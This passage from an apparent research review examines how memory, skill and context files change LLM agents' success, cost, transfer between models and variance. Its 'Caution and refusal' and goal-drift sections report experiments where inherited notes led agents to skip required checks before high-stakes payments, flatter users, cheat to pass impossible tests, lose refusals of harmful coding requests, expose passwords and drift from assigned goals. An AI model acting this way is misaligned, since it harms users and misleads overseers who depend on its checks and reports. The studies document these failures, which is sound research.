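In a single run, an agent can follow a memory it should have rejected and neglect one it should have followed. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, an agent had to add all of a user's friends and coworkers on a payment app. It followed a stored rule to find people through the phone's contact search, but neglected another rule to keep requesting pages until a list was complete. The search returned only five of the six friends, and the agent never added the sixth.

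The two failures can coexist because an agent can see a memory's topic and wording but usually can't tell whether it is correct or still applies. A false rule that closely matches the task can therefore seem more useful than a true but vague one. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that agents often applied plausible skills mechanically, missed a condition, or kept assumptions that no longer held. They point out that even a good skill can lead to these failures if the agent misjudges when to use it.

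Agents are more likely to neglect a memory when they have to find and open it themselves, when its advice is vague, or when several stored values compete. They are more likely to over-follow a memory when the old task closely resembles the new one but differs in an important detail, and when the memory supplies a command or code they can copy. Over-following does more harm when nothing reveals the mistake before the task ends. These conditions come from separate experiments, so their relative importance is unknown.

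Whether memory helps or hurts also depends on the model. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ExpeL's memory lowered Llama-4-Scout's success on household tasks from 29.3% to 7.2%, but raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 70.4% to 88.0% and Gemma-4-31B's from 72.7% to 96.7%. Llama may have written worse lessons or been worse at judging when to use them.

Telling an agent to trust its memory less can make it ignore good memories as well as bad ones. For example, Huang's instruction to put the task before the skill caused about as many failures as it reversed. WikiTrace both reduced regression and increased gain, which suggests that agents can avoid some of this trade-off if they can check doubtful memories.

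## Changes in conduct that success rates do not show

A loaded file can change how an agent works, how much the work costs and how careful the agent is, even if the agent solves about as many tasks as before. The best-studied examples are repository context files, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which describe a software project's layout, the commands to run and the conventions to follow. The coding agent's harness loads the file at the start of every session. More than 60,000 public repositories have one.

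### More work for the same success

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four coding agents on two sets of Python tasks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks from popular repositories without context files. CtxBench, built for the study, has 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written a context file. Each agent attempted each task once with no context file and once with a file its own model had written. On CtxBench, it also attempted each task once with the developers' file.

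Success rates barely changed. Model-written files lowered them by an average of 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and 2 points on CtxBench (p = 0.37), while developers' files raised them by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). Developers' files did better than model-written ones (p = 0.038), but this difference wouldn't be significant after correcting for the four comparisons made. Gloaguen and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that context files "generally reduce" success, but in their latest version they report no significant effect compared with having no file.

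The agents did more work, however. The table shows the average steps and cost per task on CtxBench.

| Model | Steps, no file | Steps, model-written | Steps, developers' | Cost, no file | Cost, model-written | Cost, developers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.7 | 46.5 | 45.3 | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 13.6 | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 40.6 | 46.9 | 46.6 | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
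| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.5 | 34.2 | 32.8 | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

Model-written files raised cost by an average of 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CtxBench. Much of the CtxBench increase came from GPT-5.2, whose cost rose by half, while the other models' costs rose by 11% to 16%. With both model-written and human-written files, agents ran more tests and searched, read and wrote more files. GPT-5.2 also used 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens, the text a model generates for itself before it acts.

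Agents generally used the tools that the files named. They ran `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Differences between projects may explain part of that gap, since a repository whose file mentions `uv` probably depends on it. But on the same tasks, agents also used more project-specific tools with a file than without one. Using a named tool is easy, so these counts don't show that agents followed the files' other instructions. With the skill files that Han and colleagues tested, agents met only about 60% of the requirements.

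Gloaguen and colleagues found that context files didn't meaningfully reduce the number of steps before an agent first touched a file that the real fix had changed, even though many context files describe the repository's layout. GPT-5.1 mini took longer with a context file, partly because it searched for the file and reread it when the text was already in its context.

These files can be useful even when the success rate stays flat. The tests check whether the code works, but a developer may have written the file to get agents to use the project's tools or follow its style.

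### Why another study found shorter runs

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to report the opposite. They ran OpenAI's agent Codex on 124 code changes from 10 repositories, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md file. The file reduced the median running time from 99 to 70 seconds (29%) and the median output from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens (17%).

The two groups measured different things on different tasks. Output is a small part of what an agent processes. Without a file, the average run produced 5,745 output tokens from 353,010 input tokens, and the median input was 3% higher with the file. Lulla and colleagues chose changes of at most 100 lines, while the average in CtxBench was 119. They didn't test whether the code was correct. They inspected 50 results to check that the agent had made a real attempt, but an agent that skipped useful tests would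 still have looked more efficient.

These differences may not fully explain the conflicting results. Gloaguen and colleagues found that developers' files increased GPT-5.2's reasoning tokens by 20%, and reasoning tokens normally count as output. Lulla and colleagues, using a coding version of the same model, found that output decreased.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tried to reconcile the two studies with 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three repositories. The runs again showed no clear effect of context files on success. Khatri suggests that the earlier studies disagreed because one used Codex and the other used Claude, and different tasks are informative for each agent. But two of the four agents that Gloaguen and colleagues tested ran on Codex, and Lulla and colleagues didn't measure success at all.

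In the same experiment, one repository's file included a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude ran the whole suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and 1.67 times when it could look the information up. Attempts with either form of access took about 24% less time. These figures come from five tasks and an analysis that Khatri added afterwards, so the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.125 for the time). In another repository, whose tests are fast, runs with context were slower. The two studies may differ partly because their files contained different instructions, since a file with instructions to test more would lengthen a run and one with a warning against slow tests would shorten it.

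### Shorter skills at the same cost

If cost depends on what a file instructs the agent to do, shortening the file should save little unless it also changes what the agent does. Xu and Wu (2026) tested this in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, using 40 SkillsBench tasks with three attempts per condition. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 mini, the smaller of their two models.

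| Skill | Length in tokens | Total tokens per task | Cost per task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 47,435 | $0.0078 | 26.7% |
| Original | 4,550 | 47,529 | $0.0062 | 42.5% |
| Some sentences removed by a program | 3,566 | 46,089 | $0.0066 | 44.2% |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.5 as plain text | 2,785 | 50,726 | $0.0066 | 37.5% |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.5 under headings | 2,981 | 48,981 | $0.0075 | 29.2% |
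| Selected parts only | 2,080 | 46,072 | $0.0071 | 34.2% |

None of the shorter versions of the skill was cheaper to use than the original. An agent's harness sends the whole conversation so far to the model at every step, and providers charge less for text they have recently processed. That lower rate applied to 95% of the input, so shortening the skill removed some of the cheapest tokens. Most of the bill came from the agent's own reading, commands and output.

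The title is too broad. On the larger model, GPT-5.5, the version with headings cost $0.0347 per task, about 15% less than the original's $0.0406. Xu and Wu don't report an interval for that difference, and the success rate was also lower, at 55.8% compared with 64.2%. On the smaller model, the version with headings lowered success by 13.3 points (interval 4.2 to 22.5), although the p-value after correction for multiple comparisons was 0.08.

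### Ways of measuring conduct

Counting tool calls is simple, but it loses their order. Suppose one agent exports a shop's March orders by setting the dates, pressing Export, pressing Apply and pressing Export again. A successor with a skill file for the task sets the dates, presses Apply, presses Export and checks the rows. Both get the right file in four actions. The counts differ by one export and one check, but they don't show that the successor pressed Apply before its first export.

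Edit distance, which Berlot-Attwell and colleagues used to compare lemmas with proofs, accounts for the order of actions. If we count additions too, deleting the first Export and adding the check turns the first sequence into the second, so the distance is 2, or 0.5 after dividing by the sequence length of four. The distance between arms matters only if it exceeds the usual distance between runs within an arm.

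Neither measure shows whether an action was sensible. To judge that, people or models read trajectories and code them against a rubric. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) had three models score agents that turned visual designs into web pages. Experts wrote one rubric based on visible events, such as whether the agent saved the shared colors and spacing before building any components, and a model wrote another. On the same 92 runs, the judges' average agreement was κ = 0.60 using the experts' rubric and 0.46 using the model's. Even with the experts' rubric, judges disagree often enough to obscure small differences between arms.

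Psychologists' repeated-choice tasks can reveal habits even when no single choice is wrong. *Mini-Psych-Agent* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 25 such tasks with five kinds of memory. Memory started empty in every run, so the experiment tests how an agent uses its own recent history, not state from a predecessor. On the 17 tasks with a best answer, memory raised the rate of best choices by 7.5 points (interval 3.0 to 12.3).

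The table compares agents that have no memory with agents that have their full history. Ranges cover the three models. The human column comes from neural networks that Cao and colleagues trained on people's choices.

| Behavior | Human reference | No memory | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the first choice in a two-stage game | 49% | 36–48% | 67–96% |
| Switches between card decks | 49% | 14–33% | 3–20% |
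| Picks a deck that pays in the long run | 51% | 53–61% | 70–91% |
| Pumps per balloon, where each pump adds money but may burst it | 37.4 | 2.4–3.6 | 1.5–4.3 |
| Cards turned per round, where a bad card ends the round | 5.1 | 0.9–1.8 | 0.6–0.9 |

With memory, the agents found better decks and stayed with them, but they also became repetitive. In the two-stage game, with most kinds of memory, two of the models repeated a rewarded choice 81% to 99% of the time even after the goal had reversed, compared with 25% for people. Memory had little effect on risk-taking. Agents turned somewhat fewer cards when given their full history and showed no consistent change in the balloon task. In every condition, they took far fewer risks than people.

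Repetition can also mislead a measure of how human an agent's choices are. Cao and colleagues scored each choice by the logarithm of the probability that the human model gave it. Suppose people choose A 80% of the time. An agent that always chooses A scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 on average, while people themselves score 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. The repetitive agent seems more human than the humans. Cao and colleagues therefore also estimated the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

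D = Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / p(a))

where π(a) is the agent's probability of choosing a and p(a) is the human model's. It is zero only when the two match, and for the agent that always chooses A it is 0.22. For the two models they could measure, memory made choices more predictable but didn't reliably bring D closer to zero.

### Caution and refusal

There is much less evidence on caution, refusal and goals than on task success, for which SkillsBench alone includes thousands of runs on varied professional tasks. Most of the experiments below use scenarios that researchers built to expose harm, so their rates don't estimate how often harm happens in ordinary use.

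*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-controlled experiments. An agent first did a harmless job and wrote a note about it, and a fresh session of the same model loaded that note before an unrelated task. In one experiment, the job was a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The later tasks were simulated high-stakes actions, such as sending a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account, in which the agent should have asked the user or run a check. The table shows this experiment's result and some others, mostly for strongly affected models.

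| Source of the notes | Later behavior | Model | No memory | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User waives confirmation for a chore | Acts without the required check | Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 66–81% |
| | | Opus 4.7 | under 1% | 35–58% |
| User asks for kindness after a loss | Prefers the user's weaker poem | Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
| User regrets uncritical feedback | Finds flaws in a sound argument | Opus 4.7 | about 1% | 60% |
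| Agent repairs outdated tests | Cheats to pass impossible tests | Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |
| | | Fable 5 | 18% | 19% |

The kindness and criticism notes pushed judgments in opposite directions, so the presence of a note alone can't explain those effects. Overgeneralization began when the agents wrote the notes. In one note, Sonnet wrote that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", without mentioning the chore. A model judge rated 93% of such notes as broader than what the user had said. But accurate records can mislead a successor too, since Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases when Liang and colleagues loaded the original transcript instead of a note.

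In the last experiment in the table, the tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass them only by cheating. A benchmark that counted passing tests would have recorded Opus 4.8's rise from 29% to 74% as a large improvement. Caution can also lower success rates, as when Opus 4.8 declined to issue some remembered refunds in MERIT.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) measured how memory affected an agent's refusal of harmful requests. A coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through ordinary software repairs for three rounds and condensed its experience into strategies. Asked to write harmful programs, it refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. An instruction to treat memories only as references raised the refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%.

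The effect is large, but it was measured in one model on one benchmark, and without a placebo it is unclear whether the advice itself weakened refusal.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which past shortcuts had earned good ratings. In a medical case, the agent had learned to reassure people and suggest deep breathing, and it gave the same advice to someone who had been shot. None of the models they tested gave unsafe answers without memory, but with memory an average of 71.8% of answers were unsafe, falling to 51.4% with the reference-only instruction. The histories were written to reward the wrong habit, so these cases show that agents can over-follow such a history but don't show that they often acquire one.

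*MemEvoBench* (2026) tested agents with misleading memories and found that a safety instruction reduced the average rate of unsafe responses from 76.2% to 55.5% on questions but did not help on workflow tasks.

The amount of memory may also matter. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 routine developer jobs in which following their own saved notes could expose a password. They then added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless records from other work. Exposures became more common in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's rate reached 10% (two of the 20 jobs) on one platform and 30% (six jobs) on the other. The added records discussed configurations and services, so they may have made handling passwords seem routine rather than simply distracting the agent.

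### Keeping to an assigned goal

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested whether a successor keeps its assigned goal after loading the record of an agent that abandoned it. The agents managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to cut emissions. The measure of drift at each step is

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned) / total budget

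where "aligned" is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal and "misaligned" is the money in stocks that serve the other one. With $80 of a $100 budget in profitable stocks and $20 in low-emission ones, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2.

Newer models that started fresh showed almost no drift from their assigned goal over 30 steps. The older GPT-4o-mini drifted. Menon and colleagues then had other models take over from one of its runs for 10 more steps, with 10 random seeds each. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but often failed to return to it fully. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a longer test where the assigned goal changed partway through.

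However, the successors inherited a portfolio as well as a record. In the longer test, many put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones, which counts as drift under the formula. Some may have thought they didn't need to sell. When the instructions explicitly applied the goal to existing holdings too, GPT-5-mini went from incomplete to consistent recovery. Testing a successor with the portfolio but not the record would show how much of the drift came from the record.

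Another of their tests is less open to this objection. The same model ran the fund for profit for 15 steps, and then the experimenters told it to minimize emissions instead. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, so the old portfolio didn't prevent a change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the reasoning version of Sonnet usually succeeded.

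The effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones despite pressure to treat the sickest first. Drift here was the share of possible patient pairs in the wrong order. Only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under that pressure. With five seeds and several differences between the two simulations, it isn't clear why the effect was weaker. For example, sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund, and a new agent can reorder the whole queue at once.

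## Whether stored state works when it passes to a different model or harness

A memory or skill file often helps a model that didn't write it, but the gain varies widely with the model that reads it, and some models do worse than they would with no stored state. Anyone who upgrades an agent's model or installs a public skill file relies on this transfer. Voyager tested its skill library in AutoGPT, changing the harness but keeping the same model. Experiments in 2026 have changed the model, the harness or both.

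### The writer-by-reader design

In a transfer experiment, the experimenter independently varies which agent writes the stored state and which agent reads it. Suppose models A and B each write notes about the online shop's export page. Each model then attempts the export with A's notes, with B's notes and with none. The table shows two invented sets of results, given as each model's gain in percentage points over its own score without notes.

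| | Case 1: A reads | Case 1: B reads | Case 2: A reads | Case 2: B reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's notes | +20 | +10 | +20 | +2 |
| B's notes | +12 | +2 | +12 | +10 |

In case 1, A's notes are worth 8 points more than B's to both readers, so A wrote better notes. A also gains 10 points more than B from either set, so A is the better reader. In case 2, A is still the better reader on average, but neither set of notes is better overall. Instead, each model gains 8 points more from its own notes. The fit between writer and reader is

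own-notes advantage = average gain from own notes − average gain from the other model's notes

which is (20 + 2)/2 − (12 + 10)/2 = 0 in case 1 and (20 + 10)/2 − (12 + 2)/2 = 8 in case 2. An experimenter who tested only A as a reader would see +20 and +12 in both cases, and couldn't tell whether A writes better notes or just suits its own.

### The same skills in nine combinations of model and harness

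*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same skills with three models in three harnesses. The models attempted 87 SkillsBench tasks three times with the benchmark's skills and three times without. The table shows success rates without and with skills, and the gain in points.

| Model | Codex | OpenClaw | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42.2% → 54.0% (+11.9) | 30.7% → 47.9% (+17.2) | 24.1% → 43.7% (+19.5) |
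| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.1% → 44.4% (+10.3) | 35.6% → 50.2% (+14.6) | 36.4% → 48.3% (+11.9) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.3% → 6.9% (+4.6) | 3.4% → 17.2% (+13.8) | 13.4% → 24.5% (+11.1) |

The skills helped in all nine combinations of model and harness, and the harness affected the gain about as much as the model did. Average gains by model ranged from 9.8 points for Qwen to 16.2 for GPT-5.5, and average gains by harness ranged from 8.9 points in Codex to 15.2 in OpenClaw. The runs with skills also included an instruction to consult and use them, so the gains combine the effects of the skills and the instruction.

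On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills raised the success rate in at least one combination and lowered it in another. Chance could produce much of this pattern, because each success rate comes from only three runs. If every combination solved a task half the time with or without skills, the task would still show both a gain and a loss about 95% of the time.

The trajectories are better evidence that the same skill can help one model and hurt another. In a task on scheduling exam blocks, agents could use any method, but the skills favored integer programming, an exact optimization technique. DeepSeek in Codex passed all three runs without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. In one of these timed-out runs, it left coefficients out of the formula it was optimizing, corrected the formula, and then kept debugging the search until time ran out. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with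 the same skills in the same harness. When its solver stopped early in one run, it switched to an approximate method and checked the files before finishing.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the way agents combine skills matters. On the 41 tasks with at least three skills, they kept the skills fixed and added one of three kinds of instructions. The first gave the order in which to use the skills, the second divided the work into stages with a goal for each, and the third specified which files each step needed from earlier steps. Each model ran in the harness where it had done best with skills.

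| Model and harness | No added instructions | Order | Stages | Required files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 52.0% | 52.8% | 55.3% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenClaw | 39.8% | 48.0% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, OpenCode | 21.1% | 22.0% | 25.2% | 27.6% |

Giving the order added one success in 123 runs for GPT-5.5 and for Qwen, and ten for DeepSeek. Specifying the required files added 6.5 to 11.4 points. In a task on scanned receipts, GPT-5.5 failed all nine runs under the other conditions but passed all three when the instructions told it to save the recognized text and the extracted fields as separate files. In one of these three runs, it extracted the fields again from the saved text and rebuilt the spreadsheet. However, the researchers wrote the instructions by hand for each task, so the agents also received a person's plan for solving it.

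### Transfer between strong and weak models

Developers increasingly write and test skills with the strongest models, but many deployed agents run on cheaper ones. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, gave weak models public skills that had helped a strong one. The weak models did worse with the skills than without them in six of eight combinations of model and benchmark. On spreadsheet tasks, skills raised GPT-5.4's score from 59.0% to 67.5% but lowered GPT-5.4 mini's from 48.0% to 39.5%. This contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the experiment included only skills that had helped the strong model.

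Lan and colleagues attribute the losses to steps that the skills leave implicit and only a strong model fills in. In one spreadsheet task, a weak agent stopped checking once the workbook recalculated without errors and didn't reopen the file to inspect the cells it had edited. But acting more like the strong agent wasn't enough to succeed. The researchers reduced each trajectory to a sequence of labeled steps and measured the distance between sequences on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. With the original skill, GPT-5.4 mini's average distance from GPT-5.4 fell from 0.23 to 0.11 on the spreadsheet tasks, but the smaller model solved fewer of them.

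They then had a model compare strong and weak trajectories on the same tasks and revise the skill to close the gaps. With the revised skills, the weak models beat their no-skill scores in all eight combinations, although in one combination by only one task out of 70. The revised spreadsheet skills also helped GPT-5.4, which rose from 67.5% to 76.5% with the version for one weak model and to 81.3% with the version for another. This resembles case 1 more than case 2, because spelling out the steps made the skill better for both strong and weak models. The revisions drew on other tasks from the same benchmark, so some of the gain may come from adapting the skills to its conventions.

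*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) tested skill transfer between models in both directions. Each model wrote skills from its own runs on training tasks, and the harness put the full skills in the prompt of the model using them. The table shows success on spreadsheet tasks for the three models that both wrote skills and used each other's.

| Reader | No skills | Skills by Qwen-3.5-4B | Skills by Qwen-3.6-27B | Skills by Gemini 3.5 Flash |
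|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 14.6% | 21.1% | 33.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 40.8% | 40.6% | 81.7% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.5% | 18.1% | 63.4% | 76.6% |

Every model did better with the larger Qwen's skills than with the smaller Qwen's, but the smaller Qwen gained only 18 points from the larger one's skills, while the larger Qwen gained 41. The smaller Qwen's skills reduced Gemini's success rate from 50.5% to 18.1%. They contained workarounds, such as single-line Python commands, that helped the smaller Qwen avoid errors but kept Gemini from writing complete scripts. They also included redundant checks that could use up Gemini's limited number of steps.

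Passing skills from a weaker model to a stronger one worked much better in mathematics, where the small Qwen's skills raised Gemini's score from 33.0% to 67.5%, close to the 72.6% it reached with its own skills. Tang and colleagues conclude that general procedures transfer well, but that workarounds for one model's weaknesses can harm another model.

The best agents don't necessarily write the best skills. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills written by five models on six readers. GPT-5.4 solved the most spreadsheet tasks without help, but its skills gave readers the smallest average gain, 1.7 points. Skills from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lighter model, gave the largest, 5.9 points. Across five kinds of tasks, 25% of the writer-reader pairings lowered the reader's score.

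*SkillGen* (2026) reports a similar result on household tasks, where the small model Qwen-2.5-7B wrote the best skills on average. When models read skills that other models had written, their scores stayed the same or rose in 70% of 120 comparisons. This figure includes skills that the system had rejected and treated as having no effect, so it overstates how often transfer helped. Gains exceeded 5 points in 42% of the comparisons.

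### A successor's own notes compared with another model's

The experiments don't show that a successor generally does better with its own notes than with another model's. One might expect it to, because another model's habits may not suit it. *MemCollab* (2026) describes a trajectory as a mixture of the reasoning that a task requires and the habits of the agent that produced it.

The results from Huang and colleagues allow the broadest comparison, because five of their models both wrote and read skills for all five kinds of tasks. Across the 125 published gains, models gained an average of 2.4 points from skills they had written themselves and 2.6 from skills written by other models. However, every skill compared here drew on the trajectories of the model that read it, so the results show only the effect of changing which model condenses the experience and don't test skills based on another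 model's experience.

In a separate test on spreadsheet tasks, a single model wrote two skills, one from GPT-5.4's trajectories and one from those of the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B. The skill based on GPT-5.4's trajectories helped all six models that read it, by 1.8 to 9.5 points, while the other lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points. This suggests that a successor can benefit more from a stronger model's experience than from a weaker one's, but the test included only one skill from each source.

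In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, each model wrote from its own experience. For the three models in the table above, the own-notes advantage was 17.5 points on spreadsheet tasks, 4.4 on questions about long documents, −0.1 on web search and −3.8 on mathematics. The method favors a model's own skills because it keeps a revision only if the model that wrote it scores higher with it on validation tasks. Even so, the advantage was large only on spreadsheet tasks.

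Other tests found only small differences between a model's own memories and those written by another model. In the coding experiments by Kim and colleagues, each of three models did best with its own memories or tied for best, with a lead of at most 2.5 points. Memories from other models still beat no memory by 0.3 to 1.5 points, although differences this small could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues, who tested condensed web-page memories, also found no sizable advantage when a model used memories it had written itself. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) reports that moving memories to a different dataset hurt performance more than moving them to a different model.

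A weak model may do better with a strong model's notes than with its own. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) swapped notes between two models on 97 simulated banking tasks, with four attempts per task. Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without notes, 17.0% while building its own and 28.9% with Claude Sonnet 5's. Sonnet succeeded in 24.8% without notes, 39.7% while building its own and 31.4% with Mistral's. The comparison is uneven because each model's own notes started empty, while the borrowed notes were complete from the start. But even on the last attempt, when its own notes were nearly complete, Mistral succeeded on 23.7% of tasks, which is below the 28.9% it averaged with Sonnet's notes. Sonnet succeeded on 49.5% of tasks on its last attempt with its own notes.

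Sonnet's notes helped more than Mistral's, largely because they covered more tasks that the other model hadn't solved. While building its notes, Sonnet solved 49 tasks that Mistral never solved without notes, but Mistral solved only 7 that Sonnet never did. Using the other model's notes, each model succeeded in about 31% of its attempts at these tasks, though the estimate based on seven tasks is very uncertain. The notes came from the same tasks they were tested on, and the model writing them saw the correct sequence of actions after each failure, so this experiment doesn't test transfer to new problems. All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

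### Experience from other agents in XferAgent

In *XferAgent*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared an agent's own experience with experience shared by other agents. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna on 301 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning, web search and other tools.

| Experience available | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Own and shared | 157 | 52.2% |
| Shared only | 153 | 50.8% |
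| Own only | 141 | 46.8% |
| None | 145 | 48.2% |

The paper states that the agent's own ("local") experience contributed "more strongly" than shared experience. But in its results, removing shared experience reduced the number of correct answers by 16, while removing the agent's own reduced it by only 4. The agent did slightly worse with only its own experience than with none. None of these differences is reliable, because Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same coding agent can differ by as much as 6 points.

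The ablation doesn't test transfer between models either, because the other agents used the same model. Each agent handled one difficulty level, and the amount of experience also differed between them. The practice set had 26 questions at the hardest level and 139 across the other two, so the agent for the hardest questions could draw on far more experience from the other agents than from its own work.

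A separate test combined experience from agents in two harnesses, SmolAgents and OWL. One SmolAgents agent answered 60 questions, and its average accuracy across the three difficulty levels rose from 40.4% with experience from two agents to 55.0% with experience from eight. But the number of practice runs also rose, from 40 to 160, and no comparison group used only SmolAgents experience, so the gain could come entirely from having more experience. To isolate the effect of the harness, the same agent would have to be tested separately with equal amounts of experience from SmolAgents and from OWL, gathered on the same questions.

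## How much of the variation in behavior stored state explains

Runs differ because of the task, the model, the harness and chance, as well as memory. The size of a memory effect doesn't show how much memory matters compared with these other factors, so statisticians use the variance share, the fraction of the variation in an outcome that one factor accounts for.

### From success rates to a variance share

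Let Y be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let M be the memory that the run loads, with "none" as one of the options. The law of total variance divides the variance of Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | M]) + E[Var(Y | M)]

The total variance in outcomes across runs has two parts. The first is the variance between the average outcomes under different memories, and the second is the variance that remains among runs with the same memory. Memory's share of the variance is the first part divided by the total.

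Suppose half of the runs load a memory, and the success rates are p + d/2 with it and p − d/2 without it. Each rate lies d/2 from the overall rate p, so the first part is (d/2)². An outcome that is always 0 or 1 has a total variance of p(1 − p). Therefore

variance share = (d/2)² / (p(1 − p))

For rates of 40% and 60%, p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, so the share is 0.01/0.25 = 4%. The table gives the share for this case, for the average result on SkillsBench, and for two of the tests that Sha and colleagues ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, using files that came from SkillCenter or were written for the test.

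| Comparison | Success without | Success with | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 40% | 60% | 4% |
| SkillsBench, curated skills | 24.3% | 40.6% | 3% |
| Hidden-rule tasks, oracle skill | 0% | 99% | 98% |
| Ordinary tasks, retrieved skills | 93% | 92% | under 0.1% |

The last two rows come from the same model, yet skill files account for almost all of the variance in one and almost none in the other. So no single share holds for agents in general, and each applies only to the tasks and memories it was measured on.

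A memory can be useful even if it explains a small share of the variance. The gain on SkillsBench is large enough to matter to users, but it amounts to 3% of the variance because most of the variation between single runs comes from the task and from chance. The share is also the square of the correlation between loading the memory and succeeding, and squaring makes a modest correlation, such as the 0.2 in the invented example, look tiny.

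The share also depends on the fraction of runs that load the memory. If one run in ten does, the same 20-point effect accounts for 1.5% of the variance. If every run loads it, the share is zero because M no longer varies, although deleting the memory would still cause a 20-point drop.

Averaging scores over many tasks, by contrast, increases the share of variance that a memory explains. A memory that raises success from 40% to 42% would explain 0.04% of the variance between single attempts. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated whole evaluations of 500 tasks, the scores had standard deviations of up to 1.8 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same memory would explain 0.01²/(0.01² + 0.015²), or 31%, of the variance between whole-evaluation scores. Shares based on averages therefore can't be compared with shares based on single attempts.

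### How the task changes the answer

Suppose agents always fail one task without a note and always succeed with it, but always succeed at a second task without the note and always fail with it. Across both tasks, agents succeed half the time with or without the note, so the note explains none of the variation in success, even though it explains 100% of the variation within each task.

The experiments by Yang and colleagues, which paired memories of web pages with later questions, show the same thing with real data. The questions fell into three groups: those the memory answered, similar ones it didn't answer, and ones the researchers picked at random. Putting their accuracy figures into the formula gives these shares:

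| Question | Pairs | Correct without memory | Correct with memory | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory contains the answer | 139 | 11.5% | 46.0% | 14.5% |
| Similar, but answer absent | 146 | 14.4% | 17.1% | 0.1% |
| Random | 872 | 20.5% | 26.9% | 0.6% |
| All pairs | 1,157 | 18.7% | 28.0% | 1.2% |

The 1.2% for all pairs is low partly because random questions make up three quarters of the sample. It also counts only the average effect. If the effect ΔU varies between pairs, the total contribution of the memories to the variance is

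average of (ΔU/2)² = (d² + Var(ΔU)) / 4

where d is the average effect. The memory changed the result in 176 of the 1,157 pairs, so this contribution is 176/1,157 × 1/4 = 0.038. That is 21% of the total variance of 0.179. The other 79% comes from differences between the pairs, mainly in how hard the questions were.

Within a single pair, the memory accounted for 100% of any variation in the score, because repeated requests in the same session always got the same score. The same data therefore give 1.2% if the calculation uses the average effect, 21% if it lets the effect differ between pairs, and 100% if it also sets aside the differences between pairs.

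An experimenter comparing two arms on the same tasks can reasonably set task difficulty aside. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that a task that is equally hard for every agent doesn't change how they compare. But someone predicting whether an agent's next run will succeed, without knowing the task, should include task difficulty.

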